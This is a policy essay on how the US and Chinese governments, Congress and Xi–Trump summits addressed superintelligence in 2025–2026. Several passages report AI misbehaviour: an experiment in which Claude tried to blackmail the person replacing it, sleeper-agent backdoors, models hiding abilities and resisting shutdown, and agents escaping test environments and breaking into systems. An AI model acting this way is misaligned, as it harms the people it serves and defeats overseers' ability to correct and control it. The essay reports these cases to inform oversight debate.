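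Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), also names as leaders Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The first task it lists is to keep America ahead. Townhall adds that the group will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and other failures. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should have in overseeing AI.

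Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and, according to AFP, has no background in technology. In arguing for speed, he says that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first makes them easier to address. This argument is reasonable if the danger is a Chinese cyberattack, since better American software could help stop it. It is much weaker if the danger is that nobody can control the most advanced system, because the leading country would face that problem first, and rushing to stay ahead would leave less time for testing. Clayton has also said, in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it", though he didn't specify the threat.

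The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Trump had promised something similar in September, when he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" on the day he received Xi at the White House. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that misuse SI for fraud or other crimes. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". All its targets are people or organisations. Prosecutors could perhaps charge a company whose model escaped, but only after the escape, and criminal penalties would not deter the model itself.

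The administration came closest to addressing loss of control on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the companies that had signed the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for controls by 31 December. The controls would "monitor the alignment of models" and ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". The companies committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

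The word "alignment" in a White House statement is stronger evidence of understanding than the renaming was, because alignment concerns the model's own behaviour, while the June order dealt mostly with people who attack computers. The passage about unexpected access also closely matches the summer's incidents. But officials could want such controls for today's agents without expecting superintelligence, and the company representatives may have supplied the wording. The White House also didn't say what would happen if a company's auditor found a badly misaligned model.

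### Trump on guardrails

Trump's statements about the dangers of AI have changed more than his view of regulation. In May he did not want anything that threatened America's lead. In September he called warnings about AI a hoax, and a week later he persuaded six companies to accept auditors. According to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. In the same speech he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

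Trump may object mainly to limits that somebody else imposes, which would make these positions less contradictory than they look. He accepts promises from companies and prosecutions by his own Justice Department, but not international rules, state laws or federal licensing. This would explain his policies whether or not he has a particular view of superintelligence. The word "almost" suggests that he took the risks more seriously in November than in September, but he didn't say what the bad elements were. He might have meant hackers, lost jobs or machines that disobey.

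The views of Trump's officials are easier to identify than his own. Sacks and Krishnan said in 2025 that AGI was not imminent, and the chip sales were consistent with their view. Vance understood the problem of a pause well enough to admit he had no answer to it. Bessent has done the most to get safeguards adopted, but his arguments concern dangers AI already poses. Clayton has a broad assignment and has not publicly said whether he thinks AI will surpass people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by 28 November. A definition that distinguished systems more capable than people from ordinary software would be a sign of understanding and would contradict the president's use of the term.

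Trump's measures so far do not clearly pass the test of action, because each makes sense as a response to AI that can hack or that sometimes escapes its operators. Clayton's report could change this. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes his instructions to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". A plan for stopping criminals who use chatbots would add little. But if the report planned for what the president should do if a laboratory's models began to improve themselves without human help, it would be the first clear evidence that the Trump administration was preparing for superintelligence.

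## Congress and its advisers

Two weeks after the November 2024 election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress start a government programme to build AGI before China did. This was the first of 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commissioners, who aren't legislators and can't commit Congress to anything.

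### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. A factory with orders for power transformers from a hospital and an AGI data centre might then have to fill the data centre's order first.

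The commissioners' definition of AGI is inconsistent. Systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" could include one that only equals a competent engineer, but the same sentence says AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. Either the commissioners were asking Congress to race for superintelligence without using the word, or they hadn't thought much about the difference between it and AGI. They didn't explain in the recommendation how anyone would control such a system.

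One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The full report of nearly 800 pages does not support that claim. It mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the proposed American programme. It describes a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI and make its industry less vulnerable to American restrictions, goals that a government with no interest in AGI would also have.

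The commissioners may have had evidence they couldn't publish. They received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. That possibility makes the lack of evidence in the public report less damning, but outsiders can't check it. In the late 1950s, American officials warned of a "missile gap" when the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. Critics of the commission saw the same pattern in its AGI recommendation. They also feared that declaring an American race to AGI would give Beijing a reason to start its own.

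Some critics pointed out technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a "closed model". These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft. The missing evidence about China is the more serious problem, because people can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would change the balance of power.

The recommendation is also poor evidence of what Congress thought. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that people who work in Congress deal with the most immediate problems, the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks further ahead. Its job is to raise subjects that most members of Congress haven't got to yet. Axios (2025), which interviewed Kuiken and a colleague about the proposal in February, found broad support in Washington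 for outcompeting China but little interest in regulating AI.

The AGI programme was missing from the commission's public priorities a year later. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the most ambitious proposal of 2025 was a national goal for quantum computing by 2030. One recommendation on advanced technology, including AI, was classified, so the programme may have been included there. The commissioners also proposed renting controlled chips to foreign users through the cloud instead of selling them. Renting makes it easier to cut off a customer, but a Chinese laboratory could still train a model on rented chips, which is inconsistent with treating AGI as a race. By November 2026, coverage of the commission's next report, such as UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, was about chips and the Chinese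 armed forces.

### The June 2025 hearing

Members of Congress themselves discussed superintelligence at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers 100 minutes of discussion with three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said the United States could lose a long competition by worrying too much or by letting China steal its technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

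The third witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, had worked on AI at the Pentagon. He told members that there were two races. One was the competition with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he saw as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligence whichever country built it. He wanted Congress to fund classified tests for loss of control and to consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

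Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the topic of AGI with a clip from *The Matrix*. He said, without offering evidence, that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". He also announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He also used much of his time to defend tax credits for clean energy.

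Two Republicans asked about the behaviour of AI systems. One of them, Neal Dunn of Florida, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail the person who was going to replace it. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said developers can hide such a "sleeper agent" in a model and that it is very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

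Nathaniel Moran of Texas described something close to recursive self-improvement. He expected AI systems to do their own research soon, in ways people sometimes couldn't control, and asked where the United States should draw a red line for China. Beall put the line at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, and Moran agreed. Neither of them discussed what should happen if an American company built such a system first. Fifteen months later, Anthropic reported that its models were leading about a quarter of its AI research under human supervision.

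Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced AI system, and whether any country, including the United States, could give rise to an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She requested written answers because she had run out of time.

The witnesses had little to offer on what Chinese leaders think. Beall remembered seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi during a New Year's address in 2018. He took it as a very clear sign that the leadership was serious about AI. It may have been, but it doesn't show that Xi had read the book or what he thought of superintelligence. Mahnken suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China, but two months earlier Xi had told the Politburo that those risks were unprecedented. Mahnken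 could still have been right that there was no such conversation about superintelligence, but nobody at the hearing had a way to know.

Observers disagreed about how much the hearing meant. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, was more sceptical and described mostly rhetoric about democracy and winning, with some excellent questions. The transcript fits the sceptical account better. Most members talked about chips, electricity, jobs or Chinese theft, and several who asked about safety wanted to know whether it would slow the country down. Transformer itself pointed out that Congress was then considering a long moratorium on state AI laws.

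### A bill to test for superintelligence

Three months after Beall asked for classified tests, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to require them. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presented their partnership as evidence that both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks of AI, even as the White House warned against regulation.

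In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), they define artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work on its own for long periods, in open-ended surroundings and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
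- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

Under this unusual definition, an AI only has to match people, so one no more capable than a good human programmer would qualify if it could also rewrite itself and evade its operators. A system far more intelligent than any person would not qualify if it couldn't alter itself. The senators were evidently more concerned about control than about intelligence. That is reasonable for a safety law, but it means that their "superintelligence" includes some of what other people call AGI.

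The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A computer that performs a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. Developers of such systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

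The department would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to defeat a model's safeguards. It would help Congress work out whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. It would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

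A developer would have to take part in the tests, but it could still release a model that testers found hid its abilities and resisted shutdown. The testers could report these findings and recommend ways to contain the model. Biden's 2024 memorandum had the same weakness, and testing under it was voluntary.

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" could also cause trouble. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a translation program that used informal German when asked for formal German would count. Testers would need to separate thousands of such failures from the few that matter. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the bill as an exciting step towards preventing catastrophe, with only small problems. This support is to be expected, since MIRI wants to stop superintelligence.

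The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The proposed ban and the midterms

On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump announced his new name for AI, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a more drastic bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders asked whether anyone really wants a system smarter than people that could act independently of them (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Employees of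 OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though the DeepMind engineer said he wasn't speaking for his employer.

Descriptions of the ban differ on how much it would cover. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would outlaw AGI too. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold: AI must exceed people in most domains. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill in the same narrower way. All three versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever their general intelligence, so a system that excelled at designing viruses but was poor at everything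 else might qualify.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones they hadn't yet released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar said the bill would immediately halt work on AI that develops new AI, and the US would seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

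Such a law would easily meet the test of action, but Congress hasn't adopted it, and introducing a bill takes very little support. Each chamber numbers its bills roughly in order over a two-year Congress. This one is H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, so members had introduced around 16,000 bills by then. Both versions went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times described them as unlikely to pass.

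Other members wanted faster action without a ban. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The members cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Those agents had already caused damage, so a legislator can worry about such incidents without expecting superintelligence.

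On 3 November the Democrats won the House and the Senate. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the ban's original sponsors, wrote on X that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that she doesn't lead a committee or subcommittee. But she sits on two subcommittees of House Oversight, the committee that received the House version of the ban.

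From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a ban that Republican chairmen could ignore may get a debate. It is still unlikely to become law soon. Democratic leaders would have to adopt a proposal from the party's progressive wing, and Trump, who has promised to oppose anything that stifles the technology, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

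Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Voters can have those concerns without having a view on superintelligence, so the election result doesn't show that they wanted a ban on it.

### How many of the 535

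Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the members of Congress who have spoken about AGI or superintelligence, but the transcript of the June 2025 hearing allows a small one. Sixteen members attended and 14 spoke. Five of the 14 speakers (Krishnamoorthi, Torres, Tokuda, Dunn and Moran) raised AGI, superintelligence or AI beyond human control in their own words, though only Torres and Tokuda mentioned superintelligence. The share in Congress as a whole is probably much lower, because these members had joined a committee on China and come to a hearing about AI.

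Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders, Casar and Ansari bring the total to ten, or just under 2 per cent of the 535 members. Adding the ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September would bring it to 20, or just under 4 per cent, if none of them is already included and their concern about escaped agents counts. These figures are minimums because they leave out the bills' other sponsors and anyone who raised the subject in a different committee or on local radio.

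A proper count would require searching several years of speeches, hearings and posts and reading each result, because a search for the words alone would now pick up every official who uses Trump's name for AI. Press reports can also mislead. MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* presents Clark's remarks on energy and computing power as a comment on American efforts towards superintelligence. In the transcript, Torres brings up superintelligence, and Clark answers without using the word.

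### An open legislature and a closed one

The transcript of the hearing is 78 pages long, while the Politburo's study session on AI two months earlier produced eight paragraphs. Outsiders can see which American legislators understood the idea of superintelligence, what they asked and where a witness had no good answer. They can also read proposals that failed and the text of a proposed law banning superintelligence, which Congress will probably never pass.

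China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has published almost nothing comparable. It published a five-year plan with half a sentence on general AI, but no debate in which one delegate called the goal dangerous and another a fantasy. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the members of each legislature were seriously worried about superintelligence. That would be about 11 people in Washington and about 60 in Beijing, where the legislature has nearly 3,000 members. The public would hear from most of the 11 and perhaps none of the 60, and could easily conclude that only Americans had thought about it.

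Open hearings also give members a reason to perform. Members have five minutes to ask questions on camera, which rewards playing a film clip or delivering a line about beating China. A member who is privately unsure whether superintelligence is possible gains little by saying so.

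## The three Xi–Trump meetings of 2026

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments gave separate accounts of each meeting, which outsiders can compare.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but made little progress. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

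That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could check that the other complied, but what the understanding covered was clear. The second round of AI talks never took place after Trump returned to office. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants there, describes the process as "effectively at a standstill".

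Singer, writing just before the Beijing summit, thought the chances had improved because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer wanted the two governments to hold narrow talks on how to test models. He advised Washington not to offer chips in return for Chinese promises on safety.

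### Beijing, May

The American account of the May meeting came mostly from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On the way home, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

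China's foreign ministry gave a much shorter account on 19 May, four days after Trump left. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun says the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks. He says the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but doesn't mention guardrails, a protocol or non-state actors.

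The two accounts therefore agree only that there would be more talks. Bessent's emphasis on criminals and terrorists may still have suited both sides, because neither would have to accept limits on its own AI. Writers at Fudan University similarly say that he moved attention from military rivalry to a threat the two countries share. Neither this concern nor his case for safeguards at home depends on a belief in superintelligence.

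Bessent also expected a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI, and said the government was consulting both companies about when to release them. He did not say whether he expected AI to exceed people in nearly every field, which would be a much larger claim than a jump within months.

The Fudan writers conclude that Washington had publicly accepted China as an equal in AI for the first time. Bessent called both countries superpowers, but he said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead".

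American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders had discussed chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject hadn't come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that". The Commerce Department had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. None had arrived by 25 May, when the Fudan commentary appeared. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering.

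The Fudan writers see chips as the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about AI talks. Singer wanted to keep chips and safety separate. If the negotiators held similar views, the two sides were still preparing to discuss different things, as they had in Geneva.

### Washington, September

The new talks began the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Both men are mainly responsible for economic policy, so chips and tariffs were at least as natural a subject for them as AI that humans can't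 control.

Before his talks with Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Lawmakers and AI company leaders had been urging him to seek a safety framework. At the welcoming ceremony he mentioned AI only in passing.

Xi put AI first among the subjects for discussion. In his speech at the ceremony, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". According to the Xinhua report *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (Guangming Online, 2026), he repeated the point in the talks. He also asked the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI and to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". The last request sounds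 like another complaint about export controls.

The White House published its fact sheet late the following night. Berkowitz reports that the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would cover "risks and benefits related to SI" and meet again by November. The governments would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some people compared to the Cold War's red telephone.

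The channel might help if an American laboratory's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt call from Washington could explain what had happened and help the bank's engineers stop the agents. The July attack on Hugging Face makes such an escape and break-in fairly realistic. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

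The channel would be more relevant to superintelligence if each government had to report when a laboratory's models began improving themselves without human help. Neither government has said this would count as an incident. A US company might also want to keep such a breakthrough secret from its own government, let alone China's.

### The name and the foreign ministry's reply

In the fact sheet, the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had adopted the new name only that week.

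A reporter from China's state broadcaster asked the foreign ministry about the name on 26 September. The reply appears in CCTV News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026):

> 中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法。

The spokesperson said that "China attaches importance to the US position and also respects the US wording." They added that AI was still developing and that all parties could discuss it further and seek consensus.

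The reply doesn't commit China to the new name. The spokesperson says *rengong zhineng* (人工智能, "artificial intelligence") three times, never repeats the American term, and neither confirms nor denies that Xi agreed to it. The invitation to seek consensus suggests that the two sides hadn't yet agreed on the name. The ministry may simply have wanted to avoid contradicting Trump publicly right after a successful visit.

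The reply is even weaker evidence of what the government thinks about superintelligence, because the question was about Trump's choice of words. A spokesperson could have given the same answer whether their government expected superintelligence within three years or had never considered it.

The exchange is easy to misread in translation. For Trump's phrase, the reporter used 超级智能, which is also an ordinary Chinese term for superintelligence. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so spacing can't distinguish the two. Global Times wrote in its English report that the Americans had used the term "superintelligence". Someone who read only that version might think the foreign ministry had been discussing machines that surpass people.

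Bessent's first name for the dialogue is the best evidence that its later American name had little to do with its subject. On the Monday before the summit, after talks with He, Bessent said, "it's going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue". Trump announced the new name for AI at the United Nations on Tuesday, and by Friday night the White House had renamed the dialogue too, while Beijing kept Bessent's original name.

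### Shenzhen, November

Bessent described the dialogue's aims most fully on 10 November, before he left for Shenzhen. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They also wanted to avoid misunderstandings and to alert each other promptly to serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

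These aims go further than the protocol he described in May. Keeping models away from criminals mostly depends on security at the companies that own them, whereas testing a model before release can also reveal what it does without anyone's instructions. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is close to Xi's about human control, so by November the two governments at least had similar language for part of the problem. But exchanging best practices wouldn't oblige either country to delay a model that failed its tests.

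Xi and Trump met for an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Straits Times covered the meeting in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They probably spent only a few minutes on AI, because they also had to cover trade, drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud, Taiwan and Iran, and presumably spoke through interpreters.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Xinhua readout, in which Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI's "security risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Global Times (2026) translates the first phrase as "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either security or safety, so Xi could be referring to an attack by hackers, a model that acts against its developers' instructions, or both.

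According to the readout, Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The readout uses his term for the technology when reporting his remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. This seems to be what respecting the American wording means in practice.

Trump gave a different account at the White House the next day. He said Xi also liked the name "super intelligence", then added, "Problem is, it may be too super." He said he and Xi were therefore going to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin. The Xinhua readout mentions no joint guardrails.

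Trump came closest in these accounts to saying that AI might become too capable when he used the phrase "too super", but the phrase was also a pun on the name he had chosen. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he may have been thinking of software that was already causing problems.

The Chinese experts Global Times interviewed about the meeting were more interested in stability and chips. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said officials should now carry out what the leaders had agreed. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wanted Washington to deal with new frictions. As an example, the newspaper cited the American rules of 16 November restricting remote access to advanced chips.

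### The understanding on military decisions

On 20 November, the day Trump announced the guardrails, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him calling this very important. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

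It's also unclear what the two men agreed to. Bessent first mentioned "any military decisions", but then said that SI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a program that decides which supply truck leaves a base next, while the second might exempt a single drone strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. If an officer approved an operation in the morning and a swarm of drones picked 200 targets that afternoon, a person would have been involved, but no one would have decided on any particular target.

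Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the pressure of war could weaken such a rule. The Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Liao argues that commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody has specified which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to accept or reject a target has some formal control but little time to exercise it.

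Beijing's silence could mean that Xi only agreed in general terms. It could also mean that Chinese officials considered military decisions part of "human control", or didn't want to discuss their armed forces. The last explanation is somewhat less likely because scholars at a Chinese university write openly about the Lima understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons. Most likely, Xi said something about human control that Bessent reasonably took to cover the military, but that fell short of a promise Beijing was ready to publish.

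TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even a detailed version would be weak evidence of how either leader views superintelligence, since ordinary autonomous weapons are reason enough to want such an agreement.

The officials were due to hold another AI dialogue on 27 November, eight days after the summit. United Daily News reports that both sides had confirmed the date and were again preparing under the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether they met. As of early December, neither government appeared to have published a joint document on testing, guardrails or military decisions.

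### Human control and the refusal of limits

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the leaders' approaches in Shenzhen as opposites, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. In his APEC speech rejecting outside limits, Trump also claimed that Americans had "just invented SI", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026), which quotes him in Ukrainian. Judging only by these statements, Xi seems much more worried about losing control of AI than Trump does.

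But Xi's call commits him to very little. He hasn't said who must keep control, how they would prove it, or which systems a government should forbid if they couldn't prove it. The United States and China could both accept his call without closing a data centre. The call also makes Xi look responsible beside an American president who says he wants no guardrails.

Xi may still believe what he says, and his warnings in January and July show that he didn't invent the concern for Trump. An unnamed US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks in Washington reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology, but the official might also have wanted to show that talks with Beijing were worthwhile. The only available record of what Xi said in the private part of the September meeting is Xinhua's summary, which Beijing wrote for publication,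 so it doesn't settle whether he was sincere.

Trump's refusal is an even less reliable guide to what he would accept. He talked about guardrails with Xi in May, rejected limits in September and again in his APEC speech, and announced joint guardrails a day after meeting Xi. His government had meanwhile set up the dialogue and proposed the incident channel. He may have rejected guardrails in September to reassure AI companies or to avoid looking weak before a negotiation. By late November the midterms were over and voters in both parties had shown that they opposed unlimited data centre construction, which gave him a reason to sound more cautious.

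The guardrails could be consistent with Trump's dislike of limits that others impose, since he would be negotiating them himself. "Guardrails" could also be just a phrase he used once at a press conference. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell whether Xi agreed to anything beyond further talks.

Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" was partly right. Xi does not ask for a pause, a limit on computing power or slower research in any of these accounts. In Washington he described healthy competition as "a race of catching up with one another", and Guo's statement in May put promoting AI's development before its governance. In Xi's version of human control, both countries would add controls while continuing to build more powerful systems.

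People who fear superintelligence doubt that this would work. If they are right, a leader who insists on both rapid progress and permanent human control may not be able to have both. Neither government's account suggests that Xi and Trump discussed which one they would give up.

Xi and Trump expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view". It was likely to focus on tariffs and the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January.

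## Whether anticipating superintelligence leads to better governance

Neither Xi nor Trump has shown in public that he expects superintelligence, and many people who do expect it find this alarming. They assume that foreseeing superintelligence leads leaders to choose better policies. Examples of far-sighted governments that govern well aren't enough to establish this, because those governments may govern well for other reasons.

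Here, a better policy means one that lowers the chance of disaster from very advanced AI without giving up most of the technology's benefits. Strict AI laws don't necessarily meet this definition, since a government could pass a dozen that would do nothing about a system nobody can switch off.

### Why early warning might help

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but that people and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. If the past century had run ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

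The law requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's wait would span ten months of progress at today's pace.

Some measures have to be taken early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the examples of reforming slow institutions and agreeing to share power after AGI. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead. Once a laboratory in California had a superintelligence, the US government would have much less reason to promise China a share in the benefits.

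This is a good argument for preparing, but a leader can accept it without expecting superintelligence. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend preparing despite uncertainty. A leader who thought superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a decade could justify most of what they propose.

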